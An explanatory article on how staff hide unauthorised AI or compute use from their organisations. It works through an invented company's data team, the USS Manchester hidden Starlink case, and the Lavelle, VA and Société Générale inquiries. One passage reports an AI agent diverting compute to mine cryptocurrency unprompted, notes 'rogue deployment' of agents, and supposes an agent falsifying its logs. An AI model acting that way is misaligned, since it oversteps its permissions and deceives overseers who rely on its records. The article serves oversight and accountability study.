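# Internal reporting failures that conceal unauthorised use of AI systems or compute within organisations

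## What counts as unauthorised use and as a failure to report it

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) generally have rules about which systems may run, for what purpose and on whose authority. Groups of staff sometimes break those rules and hide it from the people in charge by saying nothing, denying it when asked, editing records, or falsely telling colleagues that the use was approved. There is still little evidence about this behaviour with AI systems. The best documented case of a group hiding a system from its leaders involves a satellite internet link aboard a US warship, the USS Manchester, and much of the research on concealment at work deals with ordinary fraud. Applying this evidence to AI requires careful definitions, because leaders can be unaware of a breach either because staff deliberately lied or because nobody ever explained the rule to staff.

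### How leaders find out what is running

The head of a company with thousands of processors cannot see what each one is doing, so she relies on information from other people and machines, starting with requests for approval. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one approval system. A model begins in research, inside sealed test environments, and may then go to the company's own employees for practical work and later to outside users. It needs a safety review before each move. Leaders can use the approval records to check what should be running, but the records omit any system whose users never applied.

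Routine reports, such as weekly updates or a register of models in use, fill that gap only as far as the people writing them are candid. Logs come from the machines, so they depend less on candour, though somebody has to switch them on and somebody has to read them. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), that its automated monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The company has since widened it. Logs are also open to editing. OpenAI's own advice, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is to keep transcripts of what AI agents do in write-once storage, which nobody can change afterwards. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for instance by running programs.)

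AI systems consume compute, the processing capacity used to train or run them. Companies usually measure it in chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word more broadly to mean computational resources in general, but a finance department can count chip-hours. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) expect AI companies to track their compute closely to manage costs and plan, but see difficulty in sorting it by use. For example, a bill can show that a team used 20,000 chip-hours in a month without showing what the team used them for.

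Inspections can settle that question, but only for what the inspector looks at, and they take time and use up goodwill. The remaining source is tips, which matter more than their informality suggests. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against the organisations they worked for. Tips uncovered 43% of them, compared with 15% for internal audit and 13% for management review, and more than half of the tips came from employees. The study isn't about AI and can only count frauds that were eventually caught, but it suggests that colleagues often know about a fraud before auditors do.

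An independent record is evidence of use that the people under scrutiny do not produce and cannot alter. For example, an outside cloud provider's invoice is an independent record of what a research team used, but a spreadsheet that the team fills in is not, because the team controls its contents.

### Unauthorised use, internal deployment and shadow AI

Unauthorised use means running an AI system or using compute without the approval of the person or body whose approval the organisation's rules require. The definition depends only on whether that approval was given, not on how harmless or reckless the use was.

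Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that built it, whether or not the public can use it too. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, reserve the term for systems available only to the developing organisation. The wider sense is more useful here because a team can also hide its use of a model that customers already have. Internal use can carry greater risks because, as Kwon and Casper point out, internal systems often run with fewer safeguards than public ones and may have permission to change code, launch training runs or call on other AI systems. Stix and colleagues want companies to write down who may use their most advanced internal systems and under what conditions, and to set up a board to oversee those decisions. Without such rules, it can be hard to tell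 whether a given use was authorised.

Shadow AI is the more familiar problem, and most of it happens in companies that build no AI. The term covers AI tools that employees use for work without their employer's approval or knowledge, such as a public chatbot into which a lawyer pastes a contract. *What is shadow AI?* (Krantz, Jonker and McGrath, 2024), a page published by IBM, defines it as use without the formal approval or oversight of the IT department. Shadow AI only partly overlaps with unauthorised use. If the lawyer's firm has no rule about chatbots and doesn't know she uses one, her use is shadow AI, but it isn't unauthorised, because she didn't need anyone's approval.

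### Five ways of failing to report

Pellworth, an invented company, trains its own language models. Under its rules, an unreleased model may do no real work until a review panel has signed off, and the team responsible must enter each use in a model register. Anyone who learns of a breach must tell the head of security. A data team of six, behind on a deadline, starts using an unreleased model, K4, to clean up customer records, though no one has applied to the panel. The team runs K4 on 64 chips for ten hours a night, which uses 640 chip-hours.

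An engineer on the next team notices the job, knows the rule and tells no one. This is *silence*, and it counts as a reporting failure only because Pellworth imposes a duty to report, under which a person is punished for knowing of a violation and saying nothing. Many organisations offer something weaker, the protected disclosure, which is a report that nobody is obliged to make but for which the law or a policy forbids retaliation. Under that arrangement, the engineer's silence would be a lost opportunity but would break no rule.

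A week later the head of security asks the team's leader whether K4 is running anywhere outside the test environment. The leader says no, which is a *false denial*. A false report is a statement that the speaker knows is untrue or misleading, made to someone entitled to the truth. Replying "we finished the K4 tests in March" would therefore also be a false report, because it is misleading even though it is literally true.

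The leader now worries about the job list, which shows each night's run under the model's name, so he relabels the entries "regression tests". The list is now a *falsified record*, meaning a log, form, chart or entry that someone has altered or invented so that a check gives the wrong result. Fraud cases give a rough idea of how common this is. Of the cases that ACFE studied, 28% involved altering electronic documents or files, and 39% involved creating false paper ones.

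When a new recruit asks whether the team may really use K4 on customer data, the leader tells him the panel cleared it last month. This is a *false assurance of approval*, an untrue statement that the responsible person or body has approved a system or said no review is needed. Unlike the denial, which hides the system, the assurance leaves the system in plain view and hides the missing permission. It also spreads through people who believe it, as when the recruit repeats it to the technician who allocates chips.

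The model register has no entry for the nightly runs because the team never wrote one. Anyone who consults the register will conclude that K4 is idle, even though a *record never made* can look like mere untidiness. New York's penal law, in its section on *Falsifying business records in the second degree* (2014), treats the omission as seriously as the forgery. It covers making a false entry, altering or deleting a true one, leaving out a true entry in breach of a duty that the person knows he has, and preventing someone else from making a true entry. Preventing an entry would be the nearest description if the leader had switched off logging on his 64 chips. The statute concerns business records in general and requires an intent to defraud, which is a stricter requirement than an employer's disciplinary code would normally set.

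### What is not concealment

The most common innocent explanation is that staff don't know the rule or believe they have complied. CIR Magazine's *NCSC warns of growing cyber risks from ‘shadow AI’* summarises a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which lists unclear policies among the reasons employees turn to unapproved tools. A Pellworth analyst who assumes that clearance for one version of a model covers the next is using the new version without authority. If she tells security that everything is in order, she is wrong, but she has not made a false report because she didn't intend to mislead anyone. It is harder to classify people who suspect they lack authority and deliberately avoid asking.

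Secrecy with permission is a different case. Suppose Pellworth's chief executive and the panel approve a confidential project and tell the project's five members not to discuss it with anyone. A member who then refuses to answer a curious colleague isn't deceiving anyone with a right to know. The head of security may have such a right under the company's rules, and the instruction to keep quiet doesn't obviously remove it.

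Open refusal is at the other extreme. A team that tells the panel it will keep running K4 whatever the panel decides is plainly in breach, and the organisation's leaders know about it. Misconduct without concealment seems to be the exception, at least in fraud, where only 11% of the ACFE cases involved no attempt to conceal it.

Leaders can also conceal how AI systems are used. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides authority among an internal advisory group that recommends safeguards, company leadership that approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee that oversees the decisions. In a structure like that, executives who approve a system and then mislead the committee about it have made a false report about a formally authorised use. If the rules reserve the decision for the board, the use is also unauthorised, however senior the person who ordered it.

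### Harder cases

If a department head at Pellworth approves the K4 runs, which only the panel can approve, the use is unauthorised. Whether anyone has concealed anything depends on what she knew. If she thought the decision was hers, she made a mistake, but if she knew it wasn't and told the team otherwise, she gave a false assurance of approval. The team members who believed her have hidden nothing. In New York, even some subordinates who falsify business records have a defence. A companion section, *Falsifying business records; defense*, covers an employee who gained nothing personally and merely carried out the orders of a superior with general authority to direct his work, but it does not protect the superior.

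A rule that everyone ignores is harder to judge. The use is still formally unauthorised, but if the panel's own members know that half the company skips the register and have never objected, it is difficult to say who is being deceived, and punishing one team would look arbitrary. If everyone below a certain rank ignores the rule and nobody above that rank knows, each person is still keeping quiet about their use, and the fact that the others do the same is no defence. How staff behave before an inspection is a fair guide to whether the rule still counts, since people who update the register the night before an audit know that it does.

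Use can also be unauthorised because it goes beyond the approved purpose. If the panel had cleared K4 for tests, the nightly work on customer records would still be unauthorised. Similarly, a model OpenAI has reviewed for research needs a further review before employees use it for practical work. This may be the easiest kind of misuse to hide, because the model's name, the team and the chips all match an approval on file and only the purpose differs. It is also the easiest to commit in good faith. Kwon and Casper found that even legislation leaves the boundary between exempt research and operational internal use unclear, and a company's one-line approval for "research" is unlikely to be clearer.

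In the last case, no person is at fault, at least at first. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on training an AI agent named ROME, reports that an agent diverted processing capacity to mine cryptocurrency without being prompted to, and that security monitoring gave the first sign of it. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, uses the term "rogue deployment" for agents running without human knowledge or permission, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) judged small ones plausible. Such jobs are unauthorised use, since nobody with the power to approve them did so, but a failure to report begins only when someone, such as an engineer, finds the job and decides not to mention it. An agent that falsified its own logs would mislead reviewers as thoroughly as Pellworth's team leader did, but the remedies would differ, because a duty to report works by threatening people with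 punishment.

### Who is hiding it from whom

Management controls almost every check described so far. Pellworth's executives appoint the panel, decide what the logs capture and choose who reads the alerts. These checks work well enough against a data team, which controls none of those things, but much less well against the chief executive, who can have a project left off the job list or tell the head of security that the matter is closed. A monitoring log that the data team can neither switch off nor edit is an independent record of what the team does, but it is not an independent record of what the chief executive has ordered, because the chief executive can decide what it captures.

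The fraud figures are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. In the ACFE cases, the median time before detection was 8 months for schemes by ordinary employees, 14 for those by managers, and 23 for those by owners or executives. One likely reason is that senior people have more power over the checks. Another may be that they commit different kinds of fraud. Executives are better placed than clerks to falsify financial statements, and those schemes lasted a median of 24 months.

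Outsiders are in an even worse position because, as Kwon and Casper observe, information about internal deployment leaves a company only when the company chooses to disclose it. A regulator therefore has little evidence to contradict a false account from the company's leaders. A board has more if it can get evidence that the executives don't filter. At Pellworth, the cloud provider's invoice might be enough, provided the provider sends it to the board's own committee as well as to the finance director.

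## The hidden satellite network on the USS Manchester

In 2023 the senior enlisted sailors of the USS Manchester, a US Navy warship, ran a private satellite internet network for about four months while their leader assured the captain that it did not exist. The Navy's command investigation, a trial and an appeal provide an unusually full account of how the group hid the network and how it was discovered, though the case did not involve AI. Navy Times obtained the investigation through a freedom of information request, and KPBS published a copy with its article *'Heinous and egregious conduct' among one ship's chiefs in illegal Wi-Fi scheme*.

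### The ship and its chiefs

The Manchester is a littoral combat ship, a small warship that mostly works close to shore, and it carries 80 to 120 sailors. Two crews take turns aboard. The gold crew, under Commander Colleen Moore, left San Diego for the western Pacific in April 2023.

Chief petty officers, or chiefs, rank between the officers and the junior sailors and hold the top three enlisted pay grades, E-7 to E-9. According to KPBS, they are the Navy's middle managers and supervise most of the daily work. A ship's chiefs form a body called the chief's mess. Its most senior member, the command master chief, also links the enlisted crew to the captain. On the Manchester this was Grisel Marrero, who had a background in naval intelligence and a master's degree in business, concentrating in information security.

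The Navy restricts internet access at sea, partly to save bandwidth for operations and partly for security. The chiefs bought Starlink, a commercial satellite internet service that customers connect to through a dish. The War Zone's *The Story Of Sailors Secretly Installing Starlink On Their Littoral Combat Ship* quotes Jerry Hendrix, a retired Navy captain, as saying that the dish broke the rules on a ship's radio emissions and could have made the Manchester easier to detect. Clayton Swope, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told KPBS that the important thing is who controls the off switch. A captain who orders the ship to stop transmitting has to be certain that it has stopped, but Moore didn't know about the dish and so couldn't have it switched off.

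The Navy had not always enforced its rules strictly. The War Zone also quotes a Navy publication which said that earlier internet arrangements on ships lacked full authority to operate and "were only tolerated". The Manchester's chiefs could hardly cite that history to argue that nobody took the ban seriously, because they went to great lengths to keep their captain from finding out.

### Buying and installing the network

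Marrero and at least one other chief began buying the system in March 2023. A chief whose name the Navy has withheld bought the $2,800 kit with a personal credit card, and the others reimbursed the chief. They asked Starlink to speed up delivery so the kit would arrive before the ship sailed.

The service cost $1,000 a month. Each chief could pay either $62.50 a month or a single fee of $375. The treasurer of the ship's Chief Petty Officer Association collected the money in the association's bank account and paid Starlink from it. Sixteen payments of $62.50 come to exactly $1,000, so the organisers probably set the price expecting nearly the whole mess to join. The investigators called the arrangement a criminal conspiracy and considered any chief who started paying later to have joined it.

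The chiefs strapped the dish to a wooden pallet on a high open deck above the pilot house. They had the work done during what the Navy calls a "blanket" aloft period, when, according to the investigation, nobody enters work at that height in the deck logs. The installation therefore left no entry in the logs, an obvious place to look for it, and nobody had to omit or delete one, because the ship's ordinary procedure didn't call for it.

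Cables ran from the dish through several work areas to a router, which the chiefs kept in a trunk inside a locker for damage control equipment. Marrero switched the system on the night before the ship sailed. The signal was too weak to cover the whole ship, so during a stop at Pearl Harbor in late April or early May she bought signal repeaters and more cable at the Navy's store.

Marrero managed the network from an app on her phone. Only she knew the password, and she typed it into each chief's device herself, which kept the chiefs from passing it on. She also told them to use the network only in their rooms. No officers or junior sailors had access. Marrero later said she had installed it for morale, but the investigators pointed out that she had given nobody outside the chiefs' mess access.

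### Questions, searches and denials

Marrero named the network STINKY, and other sailors saw the name on their phones when they looked for a connection. Rumours began soon after the ship left port. The table combines the accounts in Navy Times and KPBS with the wording of Marrero's denials to the captain. *United States v. Marrero* (Thornhill, 2025), the military appeals court's opinion, quotes those denials from the trial record.

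| When (2023) | Who asked, searched or spoke | Answer or result | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | The executive officer (second in command), Commander Matthew Yokeley, asked a chief about an unauthorised network | The chief said no | The network had been running since April |
| May | Captain Moore asked Marrero whether the chiefs had such a network | "No, the CPO mess does not have Wi-Fi on board" | Marrero was running it from her phone |
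| May | A crew member who had seen the name STINKY asked Marrero about it | Marrero denied it, and soon renamed the network to look like a wireless printer | The ship had no wireless printers for general use |
| May | Moore and Yokeley searched inside the ship | They found nothing | The router was in a locker and the dish was outside, where they did not look |
| Mid-June | The same crew member asked again, because junior sailors suspected someone was hiding the password from them | Marrero denied it again | Only Marrero knew the password |
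| June | A sailor left a comment about the network in the captain's suggestion box | Marrero took it and kept it from Moore | The comment concerned a real network |
| Mid-July | A second note, asking for the Wi-Fi password, reached Moore, who questioned Marrero | "There is absolutely no Wi-Fi onboard" | The network was still running |
| July | Moore and the acting executive officer, Commander Samuel Moffett, searched inside the ship | Their own devices showed what looked like a printer, and they did not follow it up | The "printer" was the chiefs' network |
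| 14 July | Moore addressed the whole crew, with Marrero beside her | Moore announced that the ship had no secret network | The network had been running for about three months |
| August | A crew member who was leaving the ship said the network existed, and Moore and Moffett searched inside again | They did not find it | The dish was still on the outside |
| August (day not given) | Moore questioned Marrero | "No, the CPO mess does not have Wi-Fi on board" | The chiefs had used it for most of the deployment |
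| 24 August | Moore, who now knew about the dish, asked whether it belonged to the chiefs | Marrero said she "was not tracking", meaning she knew nothing about it | Marrero had known since 18 August that someone had found it |

Moore asked about the rumours repeatedly and searched the ship three times. But she put her questions to the person who was running the network, and every search covered only the inside of the ship, although a satellite dish needs a clear view of the sky. In July she and Moffett had the evidence on their screens, but to recognise it they would have needed to know that the ship had no such printer, or to ask someone who did.

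The new name was a small but effective falsified record. The network still appeared in the list on everybody's phone, but the name gave anyone who saw it an innocent explanation.

Moore's announcement on 14 July probably did more harm than any of the private denials. After it, a sailor who said the network existed would be contradicting what the captain had told the crew, whereas before they would have been contradicting the command master chief at most. At least one person, the departing crew member, still raised the matter again, when doing so may have been less risky.

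On 19 May, days after the first search, the Navy removed Yokeley from his post for reasons it describes as unrelated to the network. The investigators found that Moore then relied heavily on Marrero to restore the crew's morale, and thought it reasonable to suppose that she came to trust Marrero more as a result.

### The discovery and the last lies

In August the ship was at Guam, where technicians were due to install Starshield, a military version of Starlink. The chiefs knew the work would take place near their own dish and might expose it, but they agreed to leave it in place.

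On 15 August a sailor told the operations officer that the installers might find something that shouldn't be there. The officer asked no questions. Three days later a civilian technician from the Naval Information Warfare Center found the dish and told the officer on duty. The combat systems officer photographed the dish and asked a crew member what they knew. The crew member gave Marrero's name, then texted her a warning. She replied, "The gig is up."

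The dish came down that day, but the next day Marrero falsely told another crew member that it had approval for use in port, and sailors put it back up. The false assurance worked even though an officer already had a photograph of the dish, because that officer had not told the captain.

Moore learned of the 18 August discovery only on the 24th, when the operations officer mentioned having heard about it second-hand. The combat systems officer then admitted having known since the 18th and said they had been discussing it with mentors. The investigators accepted that some time to gather facts might have been appropriate but called a week's wait "wholly substandard". No officer had been using the network, so the delay shows that people can be slow to report a breach even when they have no connection of their own to protect.

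After Moore questioned her that day, Marrero called a meeting of the mess and told the chiefs that the captain knew. Two chiefs took down the dish and another volunteered to take the blame. On 25 August Moore heard a false account of who had installed it and a claim that the chiefs had used it only in port. This was a partial admission that covered what Moore could already see but hid the more serious part, the use of the network at sea.

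Moore didn't believe the story. To support it, Marrero produced altered charts of the network's data use. Navy Times reports that she and another chief altered them, while KPBS reports that the other chief downloaded the usage logs and Marrero edited them. The alterations were poorly done, and Moore noticed them. Starlink's unedited billing statements showed use at sea. These were close to an independent record, but anyone on the ship would have had to view them through an account the chiefs controlled. A more skilful forgery might have gone undetected until somebody asked Starlink for the originals.

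Marrero confessed to Moore on 26 August. The other chiefs met the captain the same day, asked Marrero to leave the room, and admitted that they had used the network in port and at sea. They handed over the equipment on 27 August.

### The claim that the captain had approved

Several people told the investigators that Marrero had misled the chiefs into thinking Moore knew about the network and had agreed to it. If true, this would clear any chief who honestly believed it.

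The investigating officer wrote that these statements "lack credibility". Only chiefs could use the network, and Marrero had changed its name at one point. To believe Marrero, a chief would have had to think that Moore had deliberately authorised a hidden network that excluded everyone but the chiefs, even her own officers. After the announcement of 14 July, the chief would also have had to think that Moore had lied about the network to her whole crew.

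The argument is more persuasive about the chiefs' mess as a group than about each member. The investigator's test was what "any reasonable Chief should have known", which doesn't establish what a particular chief knew. Marrero was willing to invent an approval, as she did on 19 August. A chief who paid in March or April, before she disguised the network's name and before the captain had denied anything, might have accepted such a story without much thought. By July it would have been hard not to wonder about it. No published account describes a chief asking Moore.

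### The trial and the appeal

The Navy removed Marrero from her post in September 2023, citing a loss of confidence, and sent her to a special court-martial, a military trial for mid-level offences. Navy Times' *Command senior chief convicted for unauthorized Wi-Fi on her ship* (2024) reports that her charge sheet accused her of wilfully arranging the purchase, installation and use of the network, and of wilfully failing to pass on the note from the suggestion box. The obstruction of justice charge was for altering the usage data, which prosecutors said she did to influence disciplinary or criminal action against another sailor.

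The U.S. Navy's *SECNAV Monthly Court Martial Report* (2024) shows that Marrero pleaded guilty to two counts of wilful dereliction of duty and two of making a false official statement. She pleaded not guilty to obstruction, and a panel convicted her of it on 8 March 2024. The military judge reduced her by one grade, to E-7, and imposed no other penalty. She had also lost a promotion to E-9, for which the Navy had already selected her. The appeals court's opinion counts three false statements instead of two and quotes all three. Neither document explains the discrepancy.

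Marrero argued on appeal that her sentence was disproportionate, because eighteen others had taken part and none had lost rank. The court rejected this argument on 19 May 2025. Thornhill distinguished her from the others because she had used her rank and her closeness to the captain to conceal and prolong the scheme.

The command investigation found that the network had compromised neither the ship nor its operations in the four months it was active, but the appeals court, citing trial evidence, described the effect on the ship's operations and on morale as "huge". The court noted that the Manchester spent the last two months of its deployment beside a pier in Guam when it could have been operating. Both can be right if the investigation's finding concerns the time when the network was active and the court's concerns what followed its discovery. The court didn't explain exactly why the ship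 stayed in port.

### What happened to the other chiefs

The investigators recommended letters of instruction, which usually end a sailor's chances of promotion, for only 11 chiefs. Captain Douglas Meagher, who commanded the Manchester's squadron, went further and ordered non-judicial punishment, a disciplinary hearing before a commander instead of a court, for every chief who had known of the network, used it, paid for it or helped to hide it. He included those who had only known of it because, as Navy Times reports, the investigators held them responsible for not reporting it.

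Eighteen chiefs and one officer went before a commander, according to Military.com's *Navy Confirms Just One More Chief, Officer Punished for Illicit Wi-Fi Network* (2024). The commander could have confined a chief to the ship for up to 60 days or halved their pay for two months, but could not have reduced their rank. The Navy said that one chief received a letter of instruction and that the officer received a letter of concern, which doesn't count as a punishment. On the public evidence, Meagher's stricter approach led to fewer letters than the investigators had proposed. The Navy declined to give further details, citing privacy law, so it is unclear whether the chiefs who had only kept silent were penalised beyond the hearing itself.

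Moore received a letter of instruction too, and Meagher withdrew the recommendation that she command a larger ship. He took into account that she had faced a conspiracy among her chiefs while working with a new and temporary second in command. Even so, she suffered a more serious known setback than nearly all of the people who deceived her. Other commanders might conclude that discovering a hidden system on their own ship would hurt their careers, which could discourage them from looking for one.

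Sources disagree about how many chiefs took part. Fortune's *Navy officer demoted for secretly installing Starlink on warship* mentions more than a dozen besides Marrero, and Navy Times more than 15. KPBS describes a group of 17 and says that all but two of the chiefs aboard paid. Military.com's article is the most exact. It lists 17 who paid, including one from a visiting helicopter squadron, and two who knew but didn't pay, which makes 19. If Marrero was one of them, the other 18 match both the number of chiefs the Navy sent to hearings and the number of participants given in the appeals court's opinion. The most likely total is therefore 19, though the Navy has not explained the differences.

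### Who controlled what the captain heard

The chiefs' position in the middle of the ship's hierarchy protected the network at least as well as the locker and the false printer did. They supervised the junior sailors who had noticed it. Their leader, Marrero, was responsible for bringing the crew's concerns to the captain, who also relied on her to find out whether rumours were true. The suggestion box existed to let sailors bypass their supervisors, but Marrero had access to it and intercepted one of the two notes known to have mentioned the network.

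Information did reach Moore by other routes. Yokeley passed on the rumours in May, the second note arrived in July, and the departing crew member spoke up in August. Moore still took the word of a trusted senior subordinate over these reports, probably because a rumour is easy to deny and the sailors who spread it had no proof. The technician who found the dish did not report to the chiefs, and the dish was a physical object that no one could explain away. Even then, the news took six days to get from the officer on duty to the captain, on a ship with about a hundred people aboard.

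A single case cannot establish how often this happens. The Manchester case is well known because a scheduled installation happened to bring an outsider to the part of the deck where the dish was, and a similar network that went undetected would have led to no investigation. It is also unclear which circumstances mattered most. Marrero was an unusually determined organiser, the chiefs' mess was small and close, and the captain had just lost her second in command. The Navy withheld many names and, when Navy Times reported the findings, had not released the supporting documents, which usually include interviews with the accused, so it is hard to tell how far loyalty, fear of Marrero or the wish to stay online kept the other chiefs quiet.

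The physical details also limit the comparison with AI. The chiefs' network needed an outdoor dish and broadcast its name to every phone nearby, so sailors with no special access knew within weeks that something was wrong. Colleagues would see no similar signs of an unapproved model running on a company's existing chips unless they had access to the job list. However, the model would be using chips that somebody else allocates and pays for, whereas the chiefs bought their own equipment and kept the bill out of the Navy's accounts.

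## False reports and falsified records in four other inquiries

The Manchester's chiefs hid a piece of equipment. Official inquiries into two wars, a hospital system and a bank describe people hiding air strikes, killings, waiting patients and trading positions from the organisations they worked for. None of these cases concerns AI or computing power, but they are useful because investigators could question those involved and compare their reports with what had happened.

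### The air strikes on North Vietnam

The United States ended its regular bombing of North Vietnam in 1968 but kept sending reconnaissance aircraft over the country, escorted by fighters. By 1971 the fighters were allowed to attack a missile or anti-aircraft site only in "protective reaction", meaning the site had fired at US aircraft or was "activated against" them, usually by tracking them with radar.

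General John Lavelle, who took command of the Seventh Air Force in Saigon that summer, interpreted this rule loosely. *Lavelle* (Correll, 2006) gives the Air Force's count of 28 missions, or about 147 individual flights, that broke the rule between November 1971 and March 1972. Lavelle's staff planned these strikes in advance, and crews were to bomb whether or not anyone fired at them. Lavelle argued that the North Vietnamese had linked their long-range search radars to their missile sites. Because the search radars were always on, he considered the defences activated against every aircraft that crossed the border.

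The false reports began on 23 January 1972, after a raid on the airfield at Dong Hoi. The lead pilot radioed that there had been no enemy reaction, and Lavelle told his director of operations, Major General Alton Slay, that they could not report "no reaction". Slay passed this on to Colonel Charles Gabriel, whose wing in Thailand flew 25 of the 28 missions. Lavelle later said he had meant that crews should report hostile radar. But Clodfelter (2026), in *Examining the Lavelle Affair 54 Years Later*, explains that the standard mission report form offered only missiles, anti-aircraft guns, small arms and enemy fighters, so intelligence staff picked one and made up the details.

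Two days after Dong Hoi, an intelligence sergeant named Lonnie Franks debriefed a crew who said nobody had fired at them but they had orders to report otherwise. Franks's supervisor told him to "make it look real", and Franks wrote that gunners had fired 10 to 15 rounds. The staff also changed the target on other reports, listing a missile or gun site when the aircraft had hit a truck or a supply area.

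Franks checked the order with the officer in charge, who confirmed it. He should have gone next to the wing's inspector general, but that officer was also the deputy wing commander and already knew, so Franks wrote to his senator instead. The letter reached the Air Force's chief of staff, General John Ryan, on 8 March, and an investigator left for Saigon the next day. According to Correll, everyone there, including Lavelle, talked freely to the investigator, and Lavelle then stopped the strikes. The false reporting had lasted about seven weeks.

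Ryan removed Lavelle from command, and the Pentagon announced that Lavelle had retired "for personal and health reasons", a cover story that lasted almost a month. Ryan thought forcing subordinates to falsify reports was a worse offence than the strikes. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14 to 2 against retiring Lavelle as a lieutenant general, which left him a major general, two ranks below his rank in Saigon.

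It is unclear how far Lavelle deceived his own superiors. Gabriel's wing also sent accurate accounts through a restricted channel, and Clodfelter traces summaries of the February and March strikes up to President Nixon. Gabriel told the Senate he had assumed that the false version was for the many recipients who had no need to know the truth. The Defense Department's general counsel doubted that a charge of falsification could succeed when the superiors had the facts, and he could show the absence of enemy fire on only one mission, against Dong Hoi. Slay, however, testified that Lavelle knew crews would report a reaction whether or not there had been one, "because he directed it".

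Later evidence changed the argument over whether the strikes themselves were authorised. Air Force Magazine's *Lavelle, Nixon, and the White House Tapes* (2007) quotes a recording of 3 February 1972 in which Nixon told his ambassador in Saigon that Lavelle's superior, General Creighton Abrams, could hit missile sites and should call it protective reaction. Nixon wanted no publicity before his visit to China. That June he said privately that he didn't want Lavelle "made a goat", then told reporters that the bombing "wasn't authorized". Air Force Magazine's *Justice Rejected* quotes a 2007 letter in which Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, supported part of Lavelle's account, writing that he had told Lavelle to take a liberal view of protective reaction.

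The tapes help Lavelle more on the strikes than on the reports. Aloysius and Patrick Casey, who publicised the tapes while writing a biography of Gabriel's deputy, concluded that all 28 missions had approval. But they found no direct evidence that the ambassador passed on Nixon's order, and several of the raids took place before Nixon gave it. The false reports began 11 days before Nixon spoke, so he can't have prompted them, although he too wanted the strikes misdescribed.

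The dispute over Lavelle's rank has continued for decades after his death. In 2010 the Pentagon, with President Obama's support, asked the Senate to restore him to full general, but the committee refused. Its chairman, Carl Levin, thought the Pentagon's analysis was incomplete, according to Air Force Magazine's *Lavelle Nomination Hits Snag*. Congress raised Lavelle to lieutenant general in the defence act for 2025, relying on a panel that had reported ten years earlier. Clodfelter also wants him restored to full general, and objects that the panel never saw documents that stayed classified until late 2015.

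### Waiting lists at veterans' hospitals

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for military veterans. In spring 2014, staff at its Phoenix hospital, including a recently retired doctor, publicly alleged that the hospital kept secret waiting lists and that as many as 40 patients had died while waiting. Under the department's rules, new patients who couldn't get a prompt appointment belonged on an official electronic list.

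The interim report by the department's Inspector General, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths* (VA OIG, 2014), found about 1,700 veterans who were waiting for primary care but were not on the electronic list that managers and head office relied on. They might therefore never have been seen. The Washington Times (2014) reported that the number on unofficial lists had passed 3,500 by August.

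Schedulers also falsified the records they did make. The department measured a patient's wait from the date the patient wanted to be seen. A scheduler could offer a patient the next free appointment and then enter its date as the one the patient had wanted, which reduced the recorded wait to zero. For a sample of 226 new patients at Phoenix, the hospital's data showed an average wait of 24 days, while the inspectors calculated 115.

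The hospital had a strong reason to produce such figures. PSNet's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), a summary on a US government patient safety site, says that the manipulation allowed Phoenix to appear to meet the department's quality measures. The interim report found that the hospital's leaders had understated waiting times in their own performance appraisals, which counted towards awards and pay. According to VA OIG (2017), criminal investigators also collected the 2012 and 2013 appraisals of nine management officials, along with 365 boxes of documents.

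Improper scheduling extended beyond Phoenix. IAVA, a veterans' organisation, noted that the interim report called the problem systemic and that the Inspector General was by then investigating 42 facilities. The department's nationwide audit, published in June 2014, found that 13% of the scheduling staff it interviewed had been told to enter a date other than the one the patient had asked for. At 76% of facilities, at least one person described such instructions. The audit also concluded that hospitals could not meet the target of seeing new patients within 14 days.

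No one has established when the practice began, but it was probably the longest-running of the four. The VA Inspector General had published 18 reports on scheduling problems and long waits since 2005. Its final report, *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014), found poor care at Phoenix but could not conclusively link it to any deaths. The list was so unreliable that staff tried to arrange an appointment for a man in his late sixties three months after he had died, although the inspectors thought an earlier visit would probably not have saved him.

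### The hidden positions at Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale, dealt in a type of warrant and hedged what he sold, so he was supposed to take little risk. From 2005 he also placed his own bets on shares and stock indices, and from early 2007 these became enormous. Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the report of the bank's own inquiry, puts his position in January 2008 at €49 billion. Closing it cost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after deducting what his hidden trading had earned the year before.

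Kerviel hid a bet that an index would rise by entering an invented sale of about the same size. The bank's systems offset the two and showed almost no risk. Asking the other party to confirm an invented trade would have exposed it, so he chose kinds that nobody confirmed straight away. Some had start dates far in the future, which the market confirms only a few days beforehand. Others were with one of the bank's subsidiaries, whose books the bank compared with its own only once a month. He cancelled and replaced each trade before it was due to be checked. The inquiry found 947 of these trades, another 115 transactions that disguised his profits, and at least nine accounting adjustments that he or his assistant removed before the month-end review.

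Between June 2006 and January 2008 the bank's control staff raised 74 alerts about Kerviel's trading, and the inquiry linked 39 of them directly to the fraud. The staff usually followed their procedures, which required them to ask for an explanation and see the discrepancy removed, but not to check whether the explanation was true. Kerviel lied, sometimes with a forged email as proof (the inquiry found seven), and then cancelled or changed the trade. This removed the discrepancy, so the staff had no further reason to pursue it.

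Warnings from outside the bank also failed to expose Kerviel's trades. In November 2007 the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to ask about his trading, mentioning purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion within two hours. The bank replied with Kerviel's own explanations. A brokerage subsidiary also sent daily statements showing how much security each trading account had to deposit. One account held only trades from Kerviel's main portfolio, but the office that received the statements didn't know this and looked at the total.

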